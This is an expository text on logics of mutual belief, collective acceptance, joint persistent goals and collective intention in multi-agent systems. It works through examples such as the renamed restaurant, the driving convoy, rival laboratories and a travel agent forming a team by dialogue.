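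B_i C_{i,j} φ does not imply B_j φ, so agent i can have a one-sided mutual belief in φ while j does not believe φ, as in the lost-message model. Cohen and Levesque note that one agent's one-sided mutual belief is not equivalent to the other's, and they define mutual knowledge of p as p together with both one-sided mutual beliefs. By the second equivalence, mutual knowledge in this sense is true mutual belief.

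One-sided mutual belief has an advantage for a program. Because it is a belief of i's, axioms 4 and 5 apply to it, so i is always right about whether it has one, whereas i can be wrong about whether an ordinary mutual belief holds. But i cannot tell a mistaken one-sided mutual belief from one that j's beliefs match, because i believes C_{i,j} φ whenever MB_{i,j} φ is true.

Miller and colleagues note that after an event everyone present could observe, a program can store C_G φ as a single sentence and use it to answer questions about beliefs nested to any depth. The stored sentence is one of the program's own beliefs, so the program has a one-sided mutual belief, whether or not the others share it.

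### The renamed restaurant

Saget and Guyomard use a story to argue that even this is the wrong attitude for some agreements. Tom and Laura live in Berlin and have lunch at a restaurant named Chez Dominique. Afterwards they mutually believe that this is its name. Laura then leaves Berlin for two years, during which the restaurant changes its name to Restaurant la Petite Maison. Tom knows about the change, but Laura does not.

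On the day of her return, they arrange lunch by phone. Laura suggests the restaurant where they have eaten before. Tom asks which one, and she answers "Chez Dominique". He says "Ok". Both have the same building in mind, so they can meet there.

Let d stand for "the restaurant's name is Chez Dominique" and r for "we are meeting at that restaurant". After the call, their beliefs are as follows.

| | Laura | Tom |
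|---|---|---|
| The name | B_L d | B_T ¬d |
| What the other believes about the name | B_L B_T d | B_T B_L d |
| What the other takes to be shared | B_L MB_{T,L} d | B_T MB_{L,T} d |
| One-sided mutual belief in the name | MB_{L,T} d | none |
| One-sided mutual belief in the meeting place | MB_{L,T} r | MB_{T,L} r |

If a dialogue system recorded their agreement on "Chez Dominique" as a mutual belief in d, it would wrongly imply that Tom believes d, when he believes the opposite. Tom lacks MB_{T,L} d only because its first level, B_T d, is false. The later levels are all true, because he believes that Laura believes d, that she believes he believes it, and so on.

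A belief-based account can still explain why Tom says "Ok" by appealing to B_T MB_{L,T} d, his belief about what Laura takes them to share. But Saget and Guyomard point out that such an account must then treat his answer as deception. This seems harsh, since Tom only wants to meet a friend for lunch. He is not trying to give Laura a false belief about the name; she already had it before he picked up the telephone.

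Their other example is harder to explain in terms of belief. Tom suggests meeting in front of the basketball court at the school he and Laura both attended. Both know that the court no longer exists. Laura still knows from the description where to go, and this time neither has a false belief for the other to exploit.

Whether a description has to be true depends on the purpose of the conversation. Suppose Laura has two postal addresses, and Tom asks her whether to send a letter to a particular one. She may be able to tell which home he means even if he gets the address wrong, but the letter will not arrive unless the address is correct.

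### How deeply beliefs need to be nested

Saget and Guyomard also object to how much computation nested beliefs require. They cite Jasper Taylor and colleagues as having proved that nesting is mostly unnecessary beyond the second level (what one agent thinks another thinks the first one thinks) if nobody is deceiving anybody. They suggest that the restaurant case may require deeper nesting because they count it as deception.

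The underlying argument is not a proof. Taylor and Carletta (1994), in *Limiting nested beliefs in cooperative dialogue*, simulated the Map Task, an experiment in which two people have slightly different maps and one describes a route to the other. A simulated participant stores what it believes is on the maps, what it thinks its partner believes, and what it thinks its partner thinks it believes. The program fills in any deeper levels, instead of storing them separately, by treating the two nested levels as mutually believed.

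Taylor and Carletta also ran the simulation with fewer and more levels. With only the first two levels, the person following the route could ask a helpful question about an unfamiliar landmark. The follower needed the third level to announce that an explanation had worked, because by then the follower understood the route but did not believe that the other person knew this.

Besides the simulation, they argue from examples that people repair misunderstandings by asking a direct question or restating what they believe, rather than by reasoning about deeper levels. The recorded Map Task conversations are a weak test of this claim because they contain few cases in which someone identified the wrong landmark. The proposal keeps mutual belief and drops only the distinctions among its deeper levels.

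One of their examples closely resembles the restaurant. Ann works at Ford and knows about a secret new version of the Escort. She can still tell Bob that "the latest Ford Escort" does 40 miles per gallon, and he will correctly take her to mean the one in the showroom. Ann believes the secret version is the latest, but she thinks Bob believes it is the showroom car, and that he thinks she believes this too. Three levels of belief are enough to represent both this example and Tom's.

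Agents need deeper nesting when they want to keep secrets. Suppose Bob is an industrial spy who has discovered the prototype and Ann's work on it, and Ann has watched his visit on a hidden camera. If neither wants to reveal what they know, each has to keep track of more than three levels. In a cooperative conversation, Ann could ask Bob which car he meant.

Taylor and Carletta treat a physics teacher who presents Newtonian mechanics without mentioning relativity as cooperative, because the teacher is not committed to the deception and can admit the simplification if a pupil becomes suspicious. Tom could do the same if Laura asked about the name. The restaurant example therefore does not require deeply nested beliefs, so their difficulty is no reason to reject an account of the example in terms of belief. The better reason to reject it is that Tom and Laura can agree on a description without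 agreeing that it is true.

### Accepting without believing

Saget and Guyomard propose collective acceptance instead. They follow the philosopher J. L. Cohen, for whom accepting a proposition means using it as a premise in relevant decisions and arguments. Acceptance is voluntary, needs no justification, and does not come in degrees. People judge an acceptance by its usefulness, so they can accept what they believe to be false.

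Two agents create a collective acceptance when one proposes φ and the other accepts it. A proposal obliges the hearer to accept it, make a different proposal or ask for one. For example, Laura describes a restaurant to Tom on the telephone, but her description fits several restaurants, so he asks for another description. She proposes "Chez Dominique" and he accepts.

In their formal version of the conversation, Saget and Guyomard swap Tom's and Laura's roles but keep the same steps. The conversation ends with a collective acceptance of the description and with one-sided mutual beliefs about which place the speaker meant and where the two are meeting. Acceptance therefore replaces mutual belief only for the description, while the plan to meet still depends on mutual belief.

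This definition has two problems. First, collective acceptance is supposed to hold from one agent's point of view, but the rule mentions only the acts. If the line went dead just before Laura heard Tom's "Ok", then under the rule, collective acceptance would still hold from her point of view. Second, in the formula Tom accepts that the description refers to the restaurant, but it is unclear that he disbelieves this. If it means only that he and Laura are using the description for that place, Tom believes it too, and ordinary mutual belief would be enough. Acceptance is needed only if the proposition is that the description is true of the place.

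Miller and colleagues avoid the problem with the dead line by defining collective acceptance through mutual belief. They write A_i φ for "agent i accepts φ" and give A_i the KD45 axioms. A group collectively accepts φ when it mutually believes that all its members accept φ, even if none of them believes φ. In their example, two people each believe that a philosopher holding a cocktail glass is drinking water, but each accepts that the drink is a martini to accommodate what they think the other believes.

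On this definition, Laura has no collective acceptance until she believes that Tom has accepted. She can still wrongly believe that the two of them collectively accept something, just as she can be wrong about mutual belief. However, a mutual belief that everyone accepts φ cannot be false, because it implies that each agent believes that it accepts φ, and Miller and colleagues assume that agents are always right about their own acceptances.

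Lorini and colleagues, in *The logic of acceptance*, tie each acceptance to an institution, in a broad sense that includes games. A player of Clue may accept, as a player, that Mrs. Red is the murderer. *Reasoning about collectively accepted group beliefs* (2011) uses an example from Margaret Gilbert in which the members of a college's Food Committee accept, in that role, that people at the college eat too much starch, though they need not accept this in another role.

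Saget and Guyomard call agreements on a description temporary, but their rule only creates such agreements. *On the dynamics of institutional agreements* (2009) defines operations that change acceptances. An announcement removes worlds that the agents had treated as possible in the context of an institution. If none are left, the agents no longer act as members of that institution, but they may be able to rejoin it by shifting their acceptances to a new proposition.

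### Public agreement and private belief

In *Grounding and the expression of belief*, Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006) present a logic in which information is grounded for a group when its members have publicly expressed it and established it as true. Members may privately disagree as long as they do not show it.

Suppose agent 0 privately believes that agent 2 is smart, but tells agent 1 the opposite, and agent 1 agrees. When agent 2 joins the conversation, agent 0 says that agent 2 is smart, and the others agree. "Agent 2 is not smart" is now grounded for agents 0 and 1, while "agent 2 is smart" is grounded for all three. Mutual belief could not behave this way, because every subgroup mutually believes whatever the whole group mutually believes.

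Grounding fits the restaurant example better than the basketball court example. For ordinary facts, φ is grounded exactly when it is grounded that every member believes φ. So if Tom's "Ok" grounds d, it is part of the public record that he believes d. That may be acceptable while he keeps the restaurant's new name to himself. But if Tom and Laura openly agree that the basketball court is gone, it cannot also be grounded that the court is there, because grounded information must be consistent. They can still accept the description for the purpose of meeting.

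Gaudou and colleagues assume that everyone attending a conversation perceives every speech act completely and correctly. In their logic, if one member believes that something is grounded for the group, then it is. In *On Modal Logics of Group Belief*, Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues prove a similar result for a group's official view, which its members need not privately share. The group has such a belief exactly when its members mutually believe that it does, and no member is ever mistaken about it. Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of publicly expressed beliefs assumes a perfect communication channel. Lorini and colleagues' logic of acceptance also rules out mistakes about the group's view, which Miller and colleagues consider too strong for common ground. Laura could never be wrong about what she and Tom had agreed. Miller and colleagues' own definition allows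 such mistakes, so it is more suitable for agents whose messages can get lost.

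## Collective intention as a joint commitment to a goal

The simplest account of a convoy adds mutual belief to the drivers' individual intentions. Suppose driver a is leading driver b home until b knows the way. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe that they have these intentions. Levesque and colleagues attribute essentially this model to the philosophers Tuomela and Miller and the computer scientists Grosz and Sidner, and argue that such intentions and beliefs are not enough to keep a convoy together.

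### How the convoy breaks up

A rational agent gives up a goal that it believes it has achieved or cannot achieve. If driver a realises that it does not know where b lives, it must give up its intention to lead b there, and the agreement does not stop it from speeding away and leaving b puzzled. If b realises that it now knows the way, it has achieved its goal and may pull over to enjoy the scenery, regardless of how a interprets this.

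Considerate drivers have the same problem if each thinks the other might make such a discovery, even if neither ever does. When a makes a turn, b may wrongly conclude that a can no longer lead, and make other plans for getting home. If car trouble forces b to stop, a may drive on, concluding that b knows the way. Even if a would wait, b may not realise this, and may keep driving a failing car for fear that a will misread the stop. Similar doubts can arise at every deeper level of belief about the other's beliefs. Levesque and colleagues conclude that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy.

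The mutual belief does not help because it concerns only what the drivers intend now, not what either will do after learning something new. In a real convoy, one would expect the drivers to keep each other in sight, b to signal on recognising the way, and a to assume until then that b is still following. Levesque and colleagues want a definition of acting together that implies this behaviour, so that the drivers need not agree to each part of it separately.

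### What it takes for one agent to be committed

The definition builds on the theory of individual commitment that Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, had developed by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. This requires a logic with time. Each possible world is now a whole history of events, and a formula is true or false at a particular moment in it. The logic has three expressions for time:

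- ◇p: p is true now or at some later moment.
- □p: p is true now and at every later moment.
- Until(s, r): r stays true until s becomes true. If s never becomes true, r stays true forever.

As before, agents have consistent beliefs and know what they believe and want. Their goals must also be compatible with their beliefs, so an agent that believes p will never be true (□¬p) cannot have the goal that p will be true at some point (◇p).

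Let p be the goal and q the agent's reason for having it. A persistent goal is then:

PGoal_i(p, q) = B_i ¬p ∧ Goal_i ◇p ∧ Until(B_i p ∨ B_i □¬p ∨ B_i ¬q, Goal_i ◇p)

In words, agent i believes that p is false, wants it to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that the reason q no longer applies. A driver might have the goal of finding a petrol station because they want to drive home, and could drop that goal after deciding to stay the night. Without q, the agent has a "fanatical" commitment, which it drops only when it believes that p is true or never will be.

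The third part of the definition is about the future, so whether an agent has a persistent goal now depends partly on what it does later. If it drops the goal on a whim, it never had a persistent goal, however determined it seemed.

An intention to perform an action is a persistent goal of having done it while believing throughout that one was doing it. The belief condition excludes an agent that acts at random and occasionally checks whether the action has happened. An intention can also have a reason, and the agent can drop the intention when that reason is gone. For example, a driver who intends to press a remote control to open the garage door can drop the intention after sitting on the remote and opening the door that way.

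### Why a team is not just a larger agent

One might try to define joint commitment by treating the team as a single agent. Mutual belief then takes the place of belief, and a mutual goal takes the place of a goal:

MG_{i,j} p = C_{i,j}(Goal_i ◇p ∧ Goal_j ◇p)

The first attempt at a joint persistent goal is therefore:

C_{i,j} ¬p ∧ MG_{i,j} p ∧ Until(C_{i,j} p ∨ C_{i,j} □¬p ∨ C_{i,j} ¬q, MG_{i,j} p)

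Suppose the two drivers set off with such a commitment, and a alone then comes to believe that p is impossible.

1. Since a believes □¬p, a no longer has ◇p as a goal.
2. Since a knows its own goals, a does not believe that it has this goal. The drivers therefore do not mutually believe that both have it, and MG_{a,b} p is false.
3. Driver b has heard nothing and still believes that p is possible, so the drivers do not mutually believe that p is impossible. Nor do they mutually believe that p is true or that their reason has gone.
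4. The mutual goal has therefore ended before any of the events that were supposed to end it. The Until clause is false, and it was already false when the drivers set off.

So they never had a joint commitment, contrary to the supposition. Levesque and colleagues credit this observation to Henry Kautz. The attempted definition works only for teams whose members can never privately discover that the goal is achieved or impossible. A single agent avoids this difficulty because, if it comes to believe its goal is impossible, it also knows that it believes this. But when one member of a team makes the discovery, the team as a whole may not know enough to stop.

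The convoy would still break up if members could drop the goal as soon as they no longer mutually believed it to be achievable, because a single doubt at any level ends a mutual belief.

In the lecture slides *Autonomous Multiagent Systems*, Stone (2005) presents the two failures together. It is too weak to require only that the agents mutually know that each intends to do its part, and too strong to require also that this mutual knowledge last until they mutually know that the activity is over.

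### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues' solution is to require less of a member who has learned something. Such a member may stop pursuing p, but must then want the rest of the team to know why. They call this attitude a weak goal, WG_{i,j} p, and it takes one of three forms:

| What i believes | What i wants |
|---|---|
| i does not believe that p is true | p to become true: ◇p |
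| i believes that p is true | this to become mutually believed: ◇C_{i,j} p |
| i believes that p will never be true | this to become mutually believed: ◇C_{i,j} □¬p |

A weak mutual goal is mutual belief that both agents have weak goals:

WMG_{i,j} p = C_{i,j}(WG_{i,j} p ∧ WG_{j,i} p)

The final definition of a joint persistent goal differs from the first attempt only in its last term:

JPG_{i,j}(p, q) = C_{i,j} ¬p ∧ MG_{i,j} p ∧ Until(C_{i,j} p ∨ C_{i,j} □¬p ∨ C_{i,j} ¬q, WMG_{i,j} p)

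At the start, both agents want p and mutually believe that they do. After that, each can assume only that the other is either still pursuing p or has learned the status of p and wants to share it. Driver a's discovery no longer makes the Until clause false, because a still has a weak goal.

The definition of joint intention parallels that of individual intention. Two agents jointly intend an action if they have a joint persistent goal of having done it while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it.

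### What changed in 1991

Cohen and Levesque revised the definition in 1991. Smith and Cohen restate it in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, citing *Teamwork*. They call the weak goal a "weak achievement goal" and give it a fourth form, in which i believes that q is false and wants this to become mutually believed.

The addition matters when a member privately learns that the goal has become pointless. Suppose a is leading b home only because b needs a bed for the night, and a friend telephones b to offer one nearby. Under the 1990 definition, the weak mutual goal has to last until both drivers mutually believe that the reason no longer holds, but b has no goal of telling a. Wilsker (1996), in *A Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration Theories*, concludes that b could abandon the commitment without telling a. Strictly, though, if b stops wanting to get home, b no longer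 has a weak goal of any form, so the Until clause is false and the drivers never had a joint commitment. Kautz found the same fault in the first attempt. With the fourth form, b can give up the trip but has to let a know.

Wilsker compared the 1990 paper with Cohen and Levesque's *Confirmations and Joint Action* (1991) and found that the later definition also requires the agents to mutually know that the Until clause is true. In the earlier definition, the clause is only a fact about how the agents will behave, so driver b could be certain that a wants to lead now without knowing that a would report a problem. Driver b might then doubt a's commitment at the first unexplained turn. The added requirement gives b grounds for expecting a report. Smith and Cohen's printed definition omits this requirement, but their proof that two agents have formed a team includes it among the conditions to establish.

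Another difference, apparently a slip, is that the mutual goal in the 1991 paper lacks "eventually" (the ◇ in ◇p), according to Wilsker. Read literally, this definition requires both agents to want p to be true now while believing that it is false now, which is impossible if their goals have to be compatible with their beliefs. Smith and Cohen's version contains the ◇.

Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, argues that *Teamwork* extends the earlier paper only by analysing joint actions performed in sequence, and that both papers are too far from any implementation. Smith and Cohen describe the formulas as a specification rather than something for agents to manipulate, which answers part of this complaint. A program can satisfy the definition without containing it, just as a sorting program doesn't need to contain a definition of "sorted".

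### From joint to individual commitment

If i and j are the same agent, a joint persistent goal is just a persistent goal. Mutual belief in a group of one is ordinary belief, since an agent believes whatever it believes that it believes. The definition therefore requires i to have a weak goal until it believes that p is true, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. Until then, i can have a weak goal only by wanting p, as a persistent goal requires.

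For two agents, a joint persistent goal implies that each also has a persistent goal of its own:

JPG_{i,j}(p, q) → PGoal_i(p, q) ∧ PGoal_j(p, q)

Agent i believes p to be false and wants it to become true, because the team mutually believes these facts at the start and agents are right about their own goals. The proof still has to show that i will go on wanting p. Suppose that, at a given later moment, i has not yet come to believe that p is true, impossible or pointless. Then the team cannot mutually believe any of these things either, because mutual belief includes i's belief. So the weak mutual goal still holds, and i still has a weak goal. Since i has none of the beliefs that the other forms of weak goal require, it must still want p.

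John Searle saw a puzzle in where individual intentions come from if joint intentions are not just the sum of individual ones. Levesque and colleagues answer that the individual intentions follow from the joint commitment. The theorem also prevents the chain of suspicion in the first convoy, since neither driver may drop the goal merely because it suspects that the other has.

Margaret Gilbert would reject the theorem. In a case described on the philosophy site Minds Online, two people set out to do something together, and each privately loses the will to finish. Gilbert holds that they still jointly intend to finish until they make this public, although neither individually intends it. Bratman holds that joint intention does require individual intentions. On Levesque and colleagues' definition, the two people never had a joint commitment, because losing the will to finish is not among the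 permitted reasons for stopping. This conclusion does not follow if q is "we both still want to do this". Under the 1991 version, either person may then give up, but has to say so.

### The duty to communicate

The most distinctive result concerns a member who discovers that the goal is impossible. Suppose i and j have a joint persistent goal, and i later believes both that p is impossible and that this is not yet mutually believed. Then i has a persistent goal of making it mutually believed:

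PGoal_i(C_{i,j} □¬p)

The joint commitment has now ended, because i no longer wants p. But the Until clause was true when the commitment began, and it also covers the period after i's discovery. The weak mutual goal therefore remains until the team mutually believes that p is impossible, and i must keep a weak goal until then. As long as i believes that p is impossible, that goal can only be to make the impossibility mutually believed. By the same argument, a member who discovers that p is already true becomes committed to making that mutually believed.

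Levesque and colleagues use contracts to illustrate the result. A party to a contract must be prepared to show that it has done what it promised. They suggest that this is why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables, and why it would be strange to sign one that only required someone to think about something.

In the repaired convoy, a and b have a joint persistent goal of completing a loop in which a leads and b follows until b knows the way home. Here b "knows the way" if there is some route that b believes leads home, so b could be wrong. The loop ends as soon as b acquires such a belief. If b believes that it knows the way and that the two do not yet mutually believe this, b is committed to establishing that mutual belief. It therefore has to signal, and can no longer just pull over to enjoy the scenery. If a realises that it does not know where b lives, it has to tell b before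 leaving. Neither driver needs to interpret every turn or stop as a sign that the other has given up, because each can expect to be told if that happens.

A joint intention requires more communication because the agents must also believe, throughout the action, that they are doing it together. One would therefore expect them to say something like "ready" at the start, so that both believe the action has begun, and "uh-huh" along the way, to maintain that belief. When the agents take turns, each must make sure the other knows when its turn has come.

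Cohen and Levesque apply this analysis to recorded conversations. *Confirmations and Joint Action* argues that theories which explain dialogue by the speakers' plans do not, on their own, explain why people confirm things so often, even in simple tasks. Cohen and Levesque derive the confirmations observed in an experiment from the assumption that the speakers jointly intend to complete the task. Levesque's *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity* extends the explanation to elaborations, requests for clarification, and words that mark the order of events. The experiment had already revealed these patterns, so explaining them supports the analysis less than a successful prediction would.

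Two agents with a joint intention are committed to the whole action, so neither will intentionally make the other's part impossible. An agent that has finished its own part may do it again if the other has had difficulty. However, a joint intention does not imply that each agent intends its own part in isolation. Someone who has agreed to help lift a piano has no reason to lift one end alone, and a general in the coordinated attack has good reason not to attack alone. An agent that discovers its partner cannot do its part may therefore refuse to do its own.

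### Forming and disbanding a team

Smith and Cohen show how agents can enter and leave a joint commitment by exchanging messages. When x sincerely asks y to perform a task, x takes on its share of a team's obligations. It must pursue the task and tell y if it learns that the task has become impossible or unnecessary. y has no such obligation yet and may refuse for any reason, which releases x from its own.

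If y confirms, it accepts the task and the duty to report. Smith and Cohen prove that when the agents mutually know that the request and confirmation have occurred, they have a joint persistent goal. The proof assumes that the agents are sincere, meaning they never try to make each other believe something false, though they may still pass on false beliefs that they hold themselves.

After completing the task, y tells x, and once x believes it, both can drop the goal of getting the task done. But they remain a team, with obligations towards each other, until they mutually believe that y has finished. The report from y may not be enough to establish this mutual belief, in which case a reply from x can complete it.

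The definition does not specify how agents should reach mutual belief. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) describes one well-known policy, used by Jennings, under which agents announce that they have achieved the goal as soon as they believe they have. If every member can observe the state of the world, the team reaches mutual belief without any announcement. For example, two drivers who can both see b's front door need not radio each other that they have arrived.

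### When mutual belief is out of reach

Levesque and colleagues assume that a team can always reach the correct mutual belief about its goal. They mention, but do not analyse, the case in which an agent discovers that communication is impossible. If driver a learns that the goal is impossible, a's radio then breaks, and a believes that it will never be able to tell b, then a cannot have the goal of telling b and has no weak goal left. Their definition then has the awkward consequence that the drivers never had a joint commitment, even while both cars and both radios were working.

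A lost message causes a different problem. Suppose driver a radios driver b that it cannot find the way, wrongly trusts that b has heard, and drives off. Driver a then has a one-sided mutual belief that the goal is impossible. Its weak goal is trivially satisfied, because it believes that what it wants has already happened. Driver a therefore sees no further duty to communicate, but b is still following. Levesque and colleagues exclude such cases by restricting joint persistent goals to conditions in which the members will eventually agree. Over an unreliable channel, a careful designer would make driver a wait for an acknowledgement before treating the message as received. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023) proposes replacing mutual belief with a variant tied to the agents' actions, which agents can reach in some situations where ordinary mutual belief is impossible.

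The condition q partly solves this problem. Levesque and colleagues suggest that agents could choose a q that becomes false when an unresolvable disagreement arises or a fixed date passes. Mutual belief that q is false then amounts to an agreement to dissolve the commitment, whatever the status of the goal. An expiry date seems the better choice when communication may fail. If two drivers with synchronised clocks have agreed to give up at midnight, then at midnight each will believe that the commitment is over and expect the other to believe it, without exchanging any messages. To dissolve it because of a disagreement, they would first have to reach mutual belief that they disagree.

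Messages can have drawbacks even when they get through. Wilsker considers a group of spacecraft flying in formation to make astronomical measurements, and says the theory would need an extra rule telling the leading craft when to stop trying to contact one that has failed. He adds that a fixed requirement to communicate could be a disadvantage in some settings. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* addresses this with STEAM, a system whose agents weigh the drawbacks of sending a message against the risk of acting at cross purposes.

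### Changing one's mind

Levesque and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that once an agent believes a goal is impossible, it never changes its mind. They need a condition like this for the theorem about communication, because an agent that no longer believed the goal was impossible would have nothing to report.

The definition works quite well without this assumption. Suppose a hears that the only bridge is closed and then, before telling b, hears that it has reopened. The drivers do not mutually believe that the trip is impossible, so a must still have a weak goal. Since a no longer believes that the trip is impossible, that weak goal can only be the original one, and a has to start leading again. If the correction comes after the drivers have come to mutually believe that the trip is impossible, the commitment is over and they need to form a new one.

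Wilsker's spacecraft example shows why such corrections matter. One craft cannot quite turn to the required angle, concludes that its goal is unachievable, and reports this to all the others, not only to the leader. Another craft realises that it can compensate by turning slightly away from its own assigned angle, so the team can still achieve the joint goal. The duty to report is useful here because the first craft underestimated what the team could do.

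### Suspicion and the reasons to persist

Joint commitment begins with mutual belief that both agents want the goal, so any suspicion about this prevents it. If one party to a treaty doubts that the other shares its aims, they have no joint commitment, even if the other party thinks they do. The same is true if one party merely believes that the other thinks it is suspicious. Levesque and colleagues observe that this is why treaties usually provide for verification, which can calm suspicions as they arise. Their definition states what an agent would have to recognise in a sincere partner, but they offer no method for doing so.

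The effect of a later suspicion depends on what it concerns. Driver b may suspect that a has learned something discouraging and is about to say so. Driver a can still have a weak goal in that case, and b has to carry on. But if b comes to suspect that a has simply deserted, b no longer believes that a has a weak goal of any kind. The weak mutual goal then fails, which again means that the drivers never had a joint commitment. Under this definition, a joint commitment can therefore survive members learning different things about the goal, but not their losing trust in each other.

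Levesque and colleagues admit that it may seem counterintuitive for b to persist while believing that a is explaining why a had to give up, but they offer two reasons for b to do so. First, b knows that a will eventually tell it if the effort is futile, so any wasted work will end. Second, if agents quit at the first sign of doubt, the group would fall apart and the project would fail. They compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each choose what is best for themselves end up with a result that neither wants.

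The first reason is convincing when messages are quick and little effort is wasted. It is much less convincing if b has to drive another hundred miles before a can contact it. The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma explains why two agents would want to bind each other to persist, but it does not show that either has a reason to keep its word, since a player in that game does better by defecting whatever the other does. A designer can build the commitment into programs. For people, the argument depends on trust, which Levesque and colleagues describe as perhaps the most delicate part of the subject.

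## Collective intention as intentions about each other's intentions

A joint persistent goal commits each driver in a convoy to report a failure, but it doesn't require either driver to want the other to want the trip. *Collective intentions* (Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge, 2002) adds this kind of requirement. Its definition of collective intention, part of a logical theory of teamwork called TeamLog, combines members' individual intentions, their intentions about each other's intentions, and mutual belief about both. On this account, a team forms with its collective intention and exists only as long as that intention lasts.

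The definition starts from the counterpart of general belief. EI_G φ means that everyone in group G intends φ:

EI_G φ ↔ I_1 φ ∧ I_2 φ ∧ ... ∧ I_n φ

### Rival laboratories

Suppose laboratories a and b are working on the same theorem, and let φ be "someone has proved the theorem". Both intend φ. Both have presented their projects at the same conference, so they mutually believe that both intend it. But they are not working together, because each wants to be first and would be pleased if the other gave up. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge (2006), in *Awareness as a vital ingredient of teamwork*, use such competitors, who each want to achieve the same goal exclusively, to show that a team needs more than matching individual intentions.

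If laboratory a intends its rival b to give up, I_a ¬I_b φ is true. Since an agent's intentions cannot conflict, I_a I_b φ is then false. Requiring every member to intend that every member intends φ, written EI_G EI_G φ or EI_G^2 φ, therefore excludes the rivals.

It also excludes people who are indifferent to each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, two people each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. Even if this is common knowledge between them, they may not intend to visit it together, because neither has to care whether the other still wants to go.

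Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge require all the further levels too. Mutual intention, MI_G φ, means that everyone intends φ, everyone intends that everyone intends φ, and so on. As with mutual belief, an axiom and a rule replace the infinite list:

- Fixed-point axiom: MI_G φ ↔ EI_G(φ ∧ MI_G φ)
- Induction rule: from χ → EI_G(φ ∧ χ), infer χ → MI_G φ

In a model, MI_G φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world reachable from it by a chain of one or more intention arrows, whichever members of G the arrows belong to.

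The third level excludes, for example, a laboratory a that wants b to work on the theorem but does not care whether b wants a to take part. In that case I_a I_b φ is true and I_a I_b I_a φ is false. It is hard to say what this laboratory would do differently from a wholehearted partner, so a designer may be able to stop at the second level. Dunin-Kȩplicz does so for the hypothetical team of robots and unmanned aircraft. Robots that act alone need only EI_G φ, and EI_G^2 φ is enough to keep paired robots from competing with each other. The aircraft supervising the pair must also intend that the robots have these intentions.

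Other theories require less. In Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of collaborative plans, members intend the overall goal and mutually believe that they do, but have intentions about one another only in connection with particular parts of the plan. *Creating collective intention through dialogue* (Dignum, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge, 2001) objects that a changing environment may force a team to change its plan radically. An intention that a colleague stay motivated towards the goal still applies after such a change, but an intention about the colleague's part in the old plan is of little use.

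### Mutual intention without mutual belief

A group can have a mutual intention without its members realising it. Suppose two mathematicians, 1 and 2, both intend to get a theorem proved, both intend that both intend this, and so on, but 1 thinks that 2 is not interested. In the following model, p stands for "someone has proved the theorem".

| World | p | 1's belief arrows go to | 2's belief arrows go to | 1's intention arrows go to | 2's intention arrows go to |
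|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (actual) | false | v | u | w | w |
| v: 2 is not interested | false | v | v | w | v, w |
| w | true | w | w | w | w |

Every chain of intention arrows from u ends at w, where p is true, so the two have a mutual intention, though they may never speak. But at v, one of 2's intention arrows leads to a world where p is false, so 2 does not intend p there. Since v is the only world that 1 considers possible at u, 1 believes that 2 does not intend p.

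This can happen even though the axioms make agents aware of their own intentions. For two agents, MI_G p amounts to both I_1(p ∧ MI_G p) and I_2(p ∧ MI_G p). Agent 1 is aware of the first intention and agent 2 of the second, but neither has to believe anything about the other's intention. Agent 1 can therefore intend that agent 2 intend p while believing that agent 2 does not.

Collective intention therefore includes mutual belief in the mutual intention:

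CI_G φ ↔ MI_G φ ∧ C_G MI_G φ

A group that has a collective intention also mutually believes that it has one, as Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge state in a lemma:

CI_G φ → C_G CI_G φ

1. By definition, CI_G φ implies C_G MI_G φ.
2. Axiom 4 holds for mutual belief, so C_G MI_G φ implies C_G C_G MI_G φ.
3. A group that mutually believes two propositions also mutually believes their conjunction. The group therefore mutually believes MI_G φ ∧ C_G MI_G φ, which is CI_G φ.

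The awareness axioms also imply that the mutual belief in this definition cannot be false. Suppose every member believes MI_G φ. Each member i then believes that it has its own share of the mutual intention, I_i(φ ∧ MI_G φ). If i lacked that intention, it would be aware of lacking it and would hold contradictory beliefs. So every member has its share, and MI_G φ follows from the fixed-point axiom. C_G MI_G φ thus implies MI_G φ, so the first half of the definition is redundant, although including it makes the definition easier to read.

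One member alone can still be wrong, as in the lost-message case.

### What the completeness theorem guarantees

No formula can list infinitely many levels, so it matters whether the axiom and the rule capture all of them. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge prove in *Collective intentions* that the logic they use for their definition is complete. Dignum and colleagues give the completeness result for the part of the logic about intentions. The axioms of this part are K, the consistency of intentions, and the principles for EI_G and MI_G above. In its models, every world has at least one outgoing intention arrow for each agent.

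Soundness means that every derivable formula is true at every world of every such model. Completeness means that every formula true at all these worlds is derivable. So if a designer hopes that mutual intention has some property and no derivation of it exists, the reason is that the property fails in some model, like the one in which mutual intention exists without mutual belief, and not that an axiom is missing.

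The guarantee does not extend to infinite sets of premises. In any model where EI_G φ, EI_G^2 φ and all further levels are true, MI_G φ is also true. But no proof can derive MI_G φ from those levels, because a proof uses only finitely many premises, and any finite number of levels can be true while the next is false. Similarly, a team that acquired the levels one at a time would never finish.

### Forming a collective intention by dialogue

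Dignum and colleagues describe a finite route to collective intention. In their example, a travel agent has to arrange a three-week trip to Australia for a famous family, within limits on costs, times, places and activities. The trip will attract a lot of publicity, so it has to succeed even if circumstances change. The travel agent could order fixed services from airlines, hotels and activity organisers, but thinks the trip is more likely to succeed if they all care about the whole trip.

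As the initiator, the travel agent first makes a partial plan and splits the goal into subgoals. It then asks possible partners whether they have the ability and the opportunity to achieve any of these, and whether they are willing to take part. Each question has an implicit deadline, and the initiator stops considering any agent that has not replied by then. At the end of this stage, the initiator believes that a certain group could achieve the goal and that its members are willing to join, but the members do not yet intend the goal.

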